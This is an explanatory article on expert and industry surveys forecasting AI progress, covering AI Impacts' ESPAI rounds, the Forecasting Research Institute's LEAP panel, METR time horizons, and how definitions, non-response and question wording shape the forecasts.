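# Expert and industry surveys on the future course of AI technology and research

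## What forecasting surveys ask and how to read them

Expert surveys on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) ask specialists to estimate what AI systems will be able to do, and when. A typical question names an achievement, such as a machine that can carry out any task a person can, and asks for a date or a probability. Much of the recent work comes from AI Impacts, a research group, and from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a monthly panel of AI experts. Many of the questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most work. Survey designers define AGI differently, so a forecast date means little without the definition respondents were given.

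### Surveys among the other forecasting methods

Forecasters can ask experts for dates, or they can extend past trends in computing power, test scores and investment without asking for anyone's opinion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organization RAND, compared expert surveys with these alternatives and found serious weaknesses in all of them.

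The simplest alternative is to extend a trend. The computing power that developers use to train leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, and a forecaster can project that growth forward. The data are solid, but the method assumes the trend will continue, so it cannot predict a plateau or a breakthrough. In compute-centric models, the forecaster also picks a target, or anchor, typically an estimate of how much computing a human brain does, and calculates when available computing power will reach it. Those estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to such inputs can shift the forecast by decades.

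Prediction markets and crowd platforms such as Metaculus pool forecasts from many participants and react to news faster than an annual survey can. But to ask about AGI, they must define it by criteria that can be checked. These narrower criteria are easier to meet, which probably makes their forecasts earlier. Sarma and colleagues also treat large technology firms' spending as an implicit forecast, with the caveat that a firm may spend heavily only because it fears falling behind a rival.

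Survey respondents know the technical work firsthand, and a large sample shows how opinions vary across a field. But nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) concede in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

The other methods also depend on human judgment. Someone has to choose the anchor in a compute model, or decide whether a rising test score bears on general ability. A survey at least makes that judgment explicit. The methods also share information. AI researchers see the same charts that trend forecasters extend, and the Forecasting Research Institute shows its panelists historical data alongside many of its questions. The methods are therefore less independent than Sarma and colleagues imply when they argue that a shift toward earlier dates across independent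 methods strengthens the signal.

### Four kinds of source

Readers will meet four rather different things under the name of "survey", or quoted next to one.

A one-off survey of researchers records a field's views at one point in time. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. To keep the questionnaire short, they asked each person about only four of 39 tasks, which left around 250 estimates per task. The survey is part of AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) series, which had earlier rounds in 2016 and 2022. Different people respond in each round, so a change in the results can reflect a different mix of respondents as well as changes in opinion.

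A repeated panel surveys the same people several times. The main example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and plans to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first three waves drew 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, and about 1,400 members of the public. Each wave has five or six questions, and experts earn $2,000 for a full year. This design can show individuals changing their views, but LEAP's sample is much smaller than ESPAI's, and people drop out. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second.

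In a forecasting tournament, the organizers score each participant's forecasts against what happened. Tournaments gave rise to the category of superforecasters, people selected for their high measured accuracy. Most of LEAP's 60 superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community; the rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Both tested them on geopolitical questions, and it is uncertain how far that skill carries over to forecasting AI decades ahead. Sarma and colleagues see a reason for doubt in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured deliberation. Panels and tournaments overlap in practice, since LEAP, a panel, also pays prizes for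 accuracy.

A landscape review, such as the RAND review, surveys published literature rather than polling people. The RAND team synthesized existing forecasts and collected no primary data. Large language models drafted most of the text, which the human team then checked and revised. The review's expert dates come from ESPAI and LEAP, so citing it alongside those surveys as further support counts the same answers twice.

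### From a milestone to a curve

A milestone is a defined AI achievement whose date or probability respondents forecast. Its wording can be less demanding than it sounds. For example, Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in under a year if it chose to, so a milestone can be met before anyone has built the system.

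Resolving a forecast means deciding, by a rule fixed in advance, whether or how it came true. This is easy for a score on a named mathematics test but hard for a claim about what a lab could do if it tried. Without a clear rule, as Murphy and colleagues point out, forecasters with opposite views can each claim to have been right. For some broad questions, LEAP avoids this problem by asking panelists to predict what the panel itself will say in a later year. Those predictions can be checked, but they answer a slightly different question. The Forecasting Research Institute reworded its first LEAP report after readers noticed that figures presented as the chances of slow or rapid AI progress were forecasts of panelists' future answers.

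Respondents usually give several numbers per milestone. Suppose an engineer, asked when a robot will be able to clean any hotel room, answers with three years:

| Probability that it has happened | By the end of |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2029 |
| 50% | 2036 |
| 90% | 2060 |

A smooth curve through these points is a cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives the probability that the milestone has been reached by each year. The engineer sees a 10% chance of such a robot by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2036, the median. Another 40% of the probability falls between 2036 and 2060, and the last 10% covers later dates and the possibility that it never happens. It would be a mistake to report that the engineer "predicts 2036", because the engineer considers a later date just as likely as an earlier one. A planner worried about being caught unprepared should probably look at 2029 first.

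"Median" can also mean the middle person in a ranked group. The phrase "the median expert gives a 50% chance by 2036" uses both meanings. Each expert has named the year by which they see a 50% chance, and 2036 is the middle one of those years.

Two-part questions are easy to misread. LEAP, for example, asks how likely AGI is before 2100 and then, if it does happen, when. A forecaster who answers 60%, with 2050 as the median year, gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 60%). The forecaster's overall probability reaches 50% only in a later year, when the probability conditional on AGI happening reaches 83% (0.5 ÷ 0.6).

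### A wide curve and a divided field

Survey forecasts can be spread out because individual respondents are unsure, which makes their own curves wide, or because confident respondents disagree with each other. Pooling the answers hides the difference. For example, two experts might center their forecasts on 2035 and 2055, each with a standard deviation of two years, while two others both center theirs on 2045 with a standard deviation of ten years. Averaging the curves within each pair gives a standard deviation of about ten years in both cases, even though only the first pair disagrees.

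If the survey records each person's full range, a standard identity separates the two:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

For the contradictory pair, individual uncertainty contributes 4 to the total variation and disagreement contributes 100. For the unsure pair, the contributions are 100 and 0. When Murphy and colleagues applied this split to LEAP's first three waves, they found that individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement for 51%.

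Disagreement among forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty can also change separately. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026), a study of economic forecasters, found that when inflation is below its target, forecasters disagree more about where it is heading, but each stays as confident as before. A reader who saw only the spread of the pooled forecasts could wrongly conclude that each forecaster had become less sure.

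The same charts often show a third band, the confidence interval around the average forecast. It measures how precisely the survey estimates the average respondent's view, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The interval around ESPAI's 2023 forecast is narrower than the one for 2022 only because the sample was larger, and Grace and colleagues warn against reading it as a sign that opinions had converged.

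### Three definitions of the goal

Three definitions recur in the surveys. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labor (FAOL). The third, LEAP's definition of AGI, appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| | HLMI | FAOL | LEAP's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
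| Scope | Every task | Every occupation | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation |
| Standard to beat | Human workers | Human workers | The 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance |
| Cost | Cheaper than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Running cost at most five times that of equivalent human labor |
| Physical work | Included | Included | Excluded |
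| Availability | Feasible; adoption irrelevant | Machines could be built; adoption irrelevant | Commercially available |

For both HLMI and FAOL, respondents were to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. For HLMI only, they were also to assume that science continues without major disruption.

A system can meet LEAP's definition of AGI without qualifying as HLMI or FAOL, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a system on sale to any business might outperform 95% of lawyers, accountants, programmers and other desk workers on nearly everything they do, but cost twice as much as they do and be unable to do physical work such as wiring a house. It would be AGI by LEAP's definition, but its cost and its failure at physical tasks would rule it out as HLMI or FAOL. A laboratory prototype that did every task better and more cheaply than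 people, including physical tasks, would qualify as HLMI and FAOL, but it would not meet LEAP's definition if its developer refused to sell it.

Even specialists mix up these definitions. Sarma and colleagues say that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". The RAND review also pairs Grace's HLMI dates with an older, easier wording from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, about doing most human professions as well as a typical human. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's own post describes the institute's AGI question as beating top human performance, a higher standard than the 90th percentile, and omits the cost limit.

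### Time horizon

Because broad definitions are hard to resolve, survey designers also use milestones tied to an ongoing measurement. The most prominent such measurement is the time horizon, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. LEAP, for example, has asked when a model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff first establish how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying professionals to do it. They run the AI model on the same tasks several times, then fit a curve for the model's chance of success against human time. In the usual form of the curve, the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises:

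log-odds of success = a − b × log(human time)

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which an AI model's fitted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is always shorter. In March 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, which the model usually finishes several times faster than a person. The model's chance of success varies from task to task and is not even on every two-hour task. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares models with a new hire or freelancer who lacks background knowledge of the project, so the figure is less informative about an experienced employee's working day.

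Equal multiples on the scale can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight line in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

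The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, and estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The imaginary system above, which excels at desk work and fails at manual work, is an exaggerated version of this measured pattern.

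By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an updated assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models did worse where the work called for judgment. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A forecast made against one set of tasks may come due after METR has moved to another, so a survey question has to specify which set will decide the outcome.

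## Surveys of researchers who publish at AI conferences

AI researchers present most of their new work at a few large annual conferences, which publish their authors' names. A survey team can therefore write to every author instead of choosing its own experts, and can count how many don't reply. AI Impacts has used these author lists to recruit participants for every round of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI).

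### Polls before and alongside ESPAI

Researchers were already polling AI experts about human-level AI in 2009. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a much-cited early poll from 2012 and 2013. Some people at the time expected highly capable machines within a few decades, with serious risks, while others dismissed the idea as science fiction, and the two philosophers wanted to know how expert opinion divided. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

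Three years later, the first ESPAI round produced a forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. This later date is compatible with no change in expert opinion, because HLMI was a harder goal than the one in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which required only typical human performance in most professions.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that is closer to ESPAI in design. The team wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published in 2018 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, and 524 (about 20%) took part. ESPAI draws a new sample each time, but this team also recontacted people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI questionnaire, so they could see whether individuals had changed their minds.

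Zhang and colleagues asked about machines able to do "every or almost every task" that humans can do now. The word "almost" makes this milestone easier to reach than HLMI. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Zhang and colleagues also reworded or altered many other questions, so the 2019 answers are not a substitute for an ESPAI round.

### ESPAI from 2016 to 2023

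According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran the first round with Allan Dafoe, Owain Evans and Baobao Zhang, who later led the 2019 survey. The first round drew wide attention, partly because it forecast when AI would surpass people at familiar jobs. *How well can we actually predict the future?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) lists some of these forecasts: truck driving by 2027, retail work by 2031, writing bestsellers by 2049 and surgery by 2053.

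AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with almost identical questions. It invited only a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, because it was sharing the addresses with another survey, and 738 of them (17%) responded. The expected date of HLMI had barely changed in six years.

The October 2023 round was much larger, with 2,778 respondents, and it produced the first big shift in the series. Grace and colleagues give these results for the three rounds:

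| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors invited from | NeurIPS and ICML | NeurIPS and ICML (random half) | Six venues |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability that HLMI turns out extremely well | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability that it turns out extremely badly, e.g. human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share wanting more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

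In every round, respondents predicted that full automation of labor (FAOL) would come more than sixty years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although the two milestones seem nearly the same. Nobody has fully explained the gap, but the wording of the questions may account for much of it.

### How the 2023 round worked

AI Impacts identified about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them (92%) and sent them advance notice of the survey.

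For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts tested whether payment would raise the response rate before inviting everyone. It put the addresses in random order, offered the first 1,003 people a reward and offered the next 1,003 nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered $50 to everyone, including the unpaid group. Depending on their country, respondents could take the money as a gift card or a prepaid card, or give it to charity.

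The main invitations went out on October 15, and four reminders followed before the survey closed on October 24. Of the 20,066 addresses, 1,607 failed. The response rate among the remaining 18,459 was 15%, counting anyone who answered at least one question.

Software then randomly selected which questions each person received. The question about HLMI drew 1,714 usable answers, and the one about FAOL drew 774. Half of the respondents gave dates for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates. Everyone was asked about the long-run effects of HLMI, but some other questions had several versions, each shown to only about a quarter of respondents.

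Under this design, each question had few answers, so readers suspected after publication that most respondents had skipped them. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, explains that people answered on average 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. Because questions were assigned at random, the roughly 250 people who estimated a date for a given task are a fair sample of all respondents. However, a percentage based on 250 answers is less precise, with a margin of error of about six points either way, compared with two points for the full 2,778.

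### What the 2023 respondents expected

For 33 of the 39 tasks, the combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance that AI could do them within ten years. The tasks include folding laundry, writing a song that listeners could not tell from one by a star such as Taylor Swift, and beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after only 20 minutes of play. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment processing website from scratch and to fine-tune a large language model (adapt it by further training) without help.

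Respondents expected AI to take much longer to do tasks such as wiring a house, producing a machine learning paper, proving publishable theorems and solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which each carry a million-dollar award. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could do either of the mathematical tasks. AI advanced in mathematics far faster than they expected. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

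For HLMI, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and most coverage led with this change. Grace and colleagues found that the shift was clearly larger than chance would produce, using a test that limits the influence of extreme answers. They also found that the addition of four venues did not explain the shift, since the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held much the same views as the full sample.

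The thirteen-year shift in the 50% date exaggerates how far opinion moved. The 10% date shifted by only two years, from 2029. Among the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. A long-range forecast curve rises slowly around its midpoint, so a modest increase in probability can shift the 50% date by many years. A straight line between the 10% and 50% points of the 2022 forecast gives a chance of roughly one in three for HLMI by 2047. The real figure was probably a little higher, because such curves usually flatten out. In 2023 it was one in two, which is a substantial change for fourteen months.

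Researchers' forecasts had not moved steadily earlier since 2016. Of the 18 tasks that also appeared in the first round, 15 had later predicted dates in the newer surveys. The questionnaire also covered four occupations. The predicted dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons were later than in 2016, and only the date for AI researchers was earlier.

The team also estimated a date indirectly, by asking respondents how long they had worked in an area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. For example, if someone has worked on speech recognition for ten years and thinks the field has come a third of the way in that time, their answers imply another twenty years. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years that respondents gave when asked about HLMI directly. The calculation assumes a constant pace. But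 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first, so 19 years may be too long.

Respondents forecast earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022, but they did not become more alarmed. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though 48% of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more.

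Respondents were more worried about familiar harms. Some 86% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Respondents disagreed on how fast the field should go. Asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, about 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress.

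Respondents were more pessimistic about understanding the systems. Sixty-one percent said it was unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical leading system's choices.

### The December 2024 round

AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and released the report in September 2026. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences took part. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, the month the report came out.

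Because the report came out 21 months after researchers answered the survey, anyone who wanted the latest ESPAI figures in the meantime had to use the 2023 round. In April 2026, for instance, Sarma and colleagues were still quoting 2047 as the researchers' date for HLMI, two and a half years after respondents had given it. For any ESPAI date, the first thing to check is the month in which researchers filled in the questionnaire.

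### Who did not answer

In 2023, about 85% of the researchers AI Impacts reached did not take part in its survey. One reader of Grace's summary of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), objected that many AI researchers see little risk in AI, might not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently.

AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is ordinary. A 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but the rate fell as the invitation list grew, to around 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues was 53% larger than the 2023 ESPAI round but had a response rate of only 4%. A 2022 survey of researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences received responses from 327 people out of a target population of 6,323, or 5%. ESPAI's response rate was good by the standards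 of its field, but these comparisons can't show that the people who didn't respond think like those who did.

The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most recipients had little reason to accept or decline because of their views on extinction. Of the 3,270 people who opened the questionnaire, 492 (15%) left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction.

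Drop-outs matter even less in the 2023 data, because 95% of those who started reached the end. In the worst case AI Impacts considers, the missing 5% were the least worried people, and another 5%, also the least worried, skipped the second question about extinction. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

Drop-out could have biased the 2022 results more than the 2023 results, because only 73% of the 2022 respondents finished the survey. If the other 27% had all been less worried than those who finished, the true median would be at about the 32nd percentile of the recorded answers, which could be noticeably lower than the reported median. There is no sign that this happened.

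No worst-case calculation can settle the matter of the people who never replied, since there are nearly six of them for every respondent. The team therefore looked for signs of bias in what it could observe. For a large number of non-respondents it found demographic details and compared them with those of the people who took part:

| Group | Likelihood of responding, relative to all those invited | How its views differed |
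|---|---|---|
| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, good or bad |
| People who took their first degree in Asia | 84% | Earlier HLMI, higher median risk of extinction or disempowerment |
| Authors with more than 1,000 citations | 69% | Little difference on extremely bad outcomes |

Women made up only about a tenth of the researchers, so their underrepresentation can have little effect on the totals. The underrepresentation of people with a first degree from Asia matters more for the dates, because in all three rounds up to 2023 they expected HLMI significantly sooner than people with a first degree from North America. For example, if they were half of the researchers invited, a response rate at 84% of the average would make them 42% of the respondents. Correcting for this would make the HLMI date earlier and raise the risk estimates, which is the opposite of what critics of the survey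 usually suspect.

The difference between regions has persisted even though the overall forecast has changed a great deal. These researchers publish at the same conferences and read the same papers, so something other than technical knowledge must be influencing the dates they predict, but the survey data do not show what it is.

AI Impacts concludes that seniority has little effect on views of risk. This holds for citations, as 59% of researchers with more than 1,000 citations gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, compared with 58% of all respondents. But researchers with long experience were somewhat less likely to give a risk that high. The share was 51% among those with ten or more years in their field and 48% among those with twenty or more.

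A related suspicion is that people who work on AI safety were especially eager to respond and pushed up the risk figures. AI Impacts accepts that they were probably more likely to respond, but doubts that there were many. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and nearly all safety researchers would have said so. As a stronger test, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had thought about the subject a little or very little. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was also 5%.

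This test rules out the idea that a committed minority produced the result. It does less to answer the objection raised under Grace's post, that dismissive researchers stayed away, because those researchers would be missing from the low-interest group too. AI Impacts knows of a few such cases. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up about 10% of non-respondents, though AI Impacts considers that figure unlikely. The vagueness of the invitation remains the main reason to think the effect is small.

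Some critics have also wondered whether the survey was biased toward the answers its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wanted. AI Impacts says that it has little reason to please funders because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. It adds that much of the funding went to paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias.

Some selection bias would remain even if every author replied, because people who believe AI has great potential are more likely to go into AI research. Sarma and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of expert surveys. A perfect response rate would accurately show what AI researchers think, but they might still be hopeful about AI as a group.

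### Research skill and forecasting skill

Even a perfectly representative sample could be wrong about the future. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in many subjects have forecast poorly, and they see warning signs in their own data. Respondents' answers to the same question differed so much that few can be close to the truth, and small changes in wording changed the results substantially.

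People who use probability in their research do not always handle it well in a questionnaire. On questions about milestones, 206 of 2,752 participants at least once gave probabilities that fell over time, which is inconsistent because anything achieved by 2033 will also have been achieved by 2043. Some had apparently misread the format and entered three numbers that added up to 100. The team removed these answers, along with others that were incomplete or had no usable number. The exclusions came to at most 8% of the total, too few to undermine the survey.

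Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the survey's main question, when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. AI Impacts uses this figure to show that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. It also means that most of the dates are quick estimates by people who know the technology but have not studied the timing. Respondents spent about 15 minutes each on the whole survey.

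Averaging forecasts can help because errors in opposite directions cancel out, and Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many poor guesses is sometimes quite accurate. But averaging doesn't remove errors that most respondents share. If nearly everyone in a field underestimates how quickly a new method will improve, averaging 2,778 answers will not correct the mistake any more than averaging 200 would. This seems to have happened with the forecasts for mathematics.

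Grace told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that researchers' guesses should count only as weak evidence, and her position has changed little. AI Impacts now gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. First, people used to claim that nobody working in AI worried about catastrophe, and the survey showed that this was false, even if its numbers are inaccurate. Second, governments have to act on some view of the future when they decide whether to speed up or regulate a technology, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated assumptions of the people in charge.

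The first reason is stronger because it requires only that respondents report their opinions honestly. The second requires their guesses to be at least somewhat accurate, which nobody can yet check for dates decades away. AI Impacts advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates, and to respond more often by studying the issues further than by acting on the exact numbers.

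## How the wording of a question changes the forecast

In every ESPAI round, AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of the same question. The groups' answers sometimes differ by decades. Each group has hundreds of people, so the groups should hold similar views, and a large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

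A survey can collect a forecast curve in two ways. The fixed-probabilities format lists 10%, 50% and 90%, and respondents fill in how many years it will take to reach each probability. The fixed-years format lists dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and respondents fill in the probability for each. Both formats yield three points on a curve, and a person with settled beliefs would give the same curve in both. For example, someone who answers "20 years" for 50% in the first format should answer "50%" for 20 years in the second.

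In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents questions in the fixed-probabilities format and the other half questions in the fixed-years format. Each person saw only one format, to avoid confusion. The fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040, while the fixed-years group put the same chance on HLMI by 2057. The fixed-years format had also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

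The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers. If AI Impacts had used only one format, the date would have been 2040 or 2057. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The shift is still real, since both rounds mixed the two formats. Even the group with the later forecast in 2023 gave 34 years, which is shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

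The difference is already visible in the raw answers, before anyone fits or averages curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulated the median responses for both HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL):

| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
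| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

For HLMI, the median respondent put the 50% point 20 years away in one format and 40 years away in the other. The format also changed forecasts for a far more familiar subject, the job of retail salesperson. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do this job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, only about 15% of respondents put the 50% point in 2043 or later.

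One plausible explanation is that people take hints from the numbers on the form. Asking for the year when HLMI becomes 90% likely suggests that it will come eventually, while asking for the chance within ten years allows the answer "almost none". If this is right, changing the listed years from 10, 20 and 40 to, say, 5, 10 and 20 should change the curve too. The random split shows that the format matters, but not which format comes closer to what respondents believe, or whether most of them had a definite belief before they saw the question.

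### Tasks and occupations

The table also shows that, in both answer formats, respondents expected machines to be able to do every *task* long before every *occupation*. In the combined 2023 forecast, the gap was 69 years, from 2047 for all tasks (HLMI) to 2116 for all occupations (FAOL).

Both the order of the dates and the distance between them are odd. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues point to differences between the two sets of questions that could contribute to the gap.

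One possible explanation is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL group could allow for wars or other disasters that might halt research. If this explains the gap, adding the same instruction to the FAOL question should close it. By Adamczewski's figures, the FAOL group gave its milestone a 20% chance by 2051, while the HLMI group gave its own more than 50%. If the two milestones are the same event and fear of disruption is the only reason for the difference, respondents must have given science at most a 40% chance of avoiding major disruption until 2051 (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). That seems too pessimistic, so the instruction probably explains only a small part of the gap.

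The FAOL group also answered more questions beforehand. They gave forecasts for the four specific occupations, then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimated when that would happen. When they reached the question about all occupations, they had a hard case in mind, and full automation could not come before it. If these earlier questions caused the gap, it should shrink when people answer the FAOL question first, or when the HLMI group begins by naming the hardest task they can think of. Each person's FAOL date should also be close to the date they gave for the occupation they chose, which AI Impacts could check in its existing data.

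A third possibility is that people read the words differently. In an earlier draft of their paper, quoted by Bouchard (2025) in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Grace and colleagues suggested, based on their experience testing the questions, that respondents might think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". In that case, the gap should nearly disappear once both questions state that physical work counts, and it should be small for desk jobs. They also suggested that some people took FAOL to mean that employers had adopted the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. If so, a question that explicitly asked about adoption should produce about the same date as FAOL.

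If the gap survived all of these changes, the most likely remaining cause would be the word itself. "Task" may make respondents think of a short, well-defined piece of work of the kind AI already does, while "occupation" suggests a person with years of experience and responsibility for the results. ESPAI's random assignment cannot separate these explanations, because the two groups' questions differed in several ways. A better experiment would vary the instruction, the warm-up questions and the key word independently.

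There are two headline dates, and Adamczewski found that writers report the HLMI date far more often. Adamczewski proposes combining the answers to both questions, which gives a 50% chance by 2073, though part of the difference from the published dates comes from a different averaging method. A single figure makes it harder for writers to pick whichever date suits their argument. But if respondents took the two questions to be about different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either one. It seems better to report both dates and explain that nobody knows why they differ.

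### The share of a panel and the chance of a scenario

In LEAP's first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cancer cures by itself. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves hard research problems. The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched actual progress. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

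When Murphy and colleagues first released the results in November 2025, they reported these figures as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. A footnote also described the answers as probabilities. But the respondents had predicted how a vote would divide, and that can be very different from the probability of the scenario. Two invented forecasters show why:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
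|---|---|---|
| Own probability of rapid progress | 5% | 30% |
| Share of panel choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | 70% | 95% |
| Share of panel choosing "rapid" if it is not | 30% | 5% |
| Average expected share | 32% | 32% |
| Most likely share | 30% | 5% |

Forecaster A is almost sure that progress won't be rapid, but expects the panel to be divided whatever happens. Forecaster B thinks rapid progress is six times as likely as A does, and expects the panel to agree about it either way. Their average expected shares are the same:

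A: 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 30% = 32%

B: 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 5% = 32%

Reading 32% as the chance of rapid progress would be roughly right for B but badly wrong for A. The average share equals a forecaster's own probability if that forecaster expects the panel to vote unanimously and correctly.

B also has to decide which number to give. B thinks the vote will probably come out at 5%, and otherwise at 95%, which gives a weighted average of 32%. B should answer 32% if the scoring penalty grows with the square of the error, and 5% if it grows in proportion to the error. Few respondents are likely to work this out while filling in a questionnaire.

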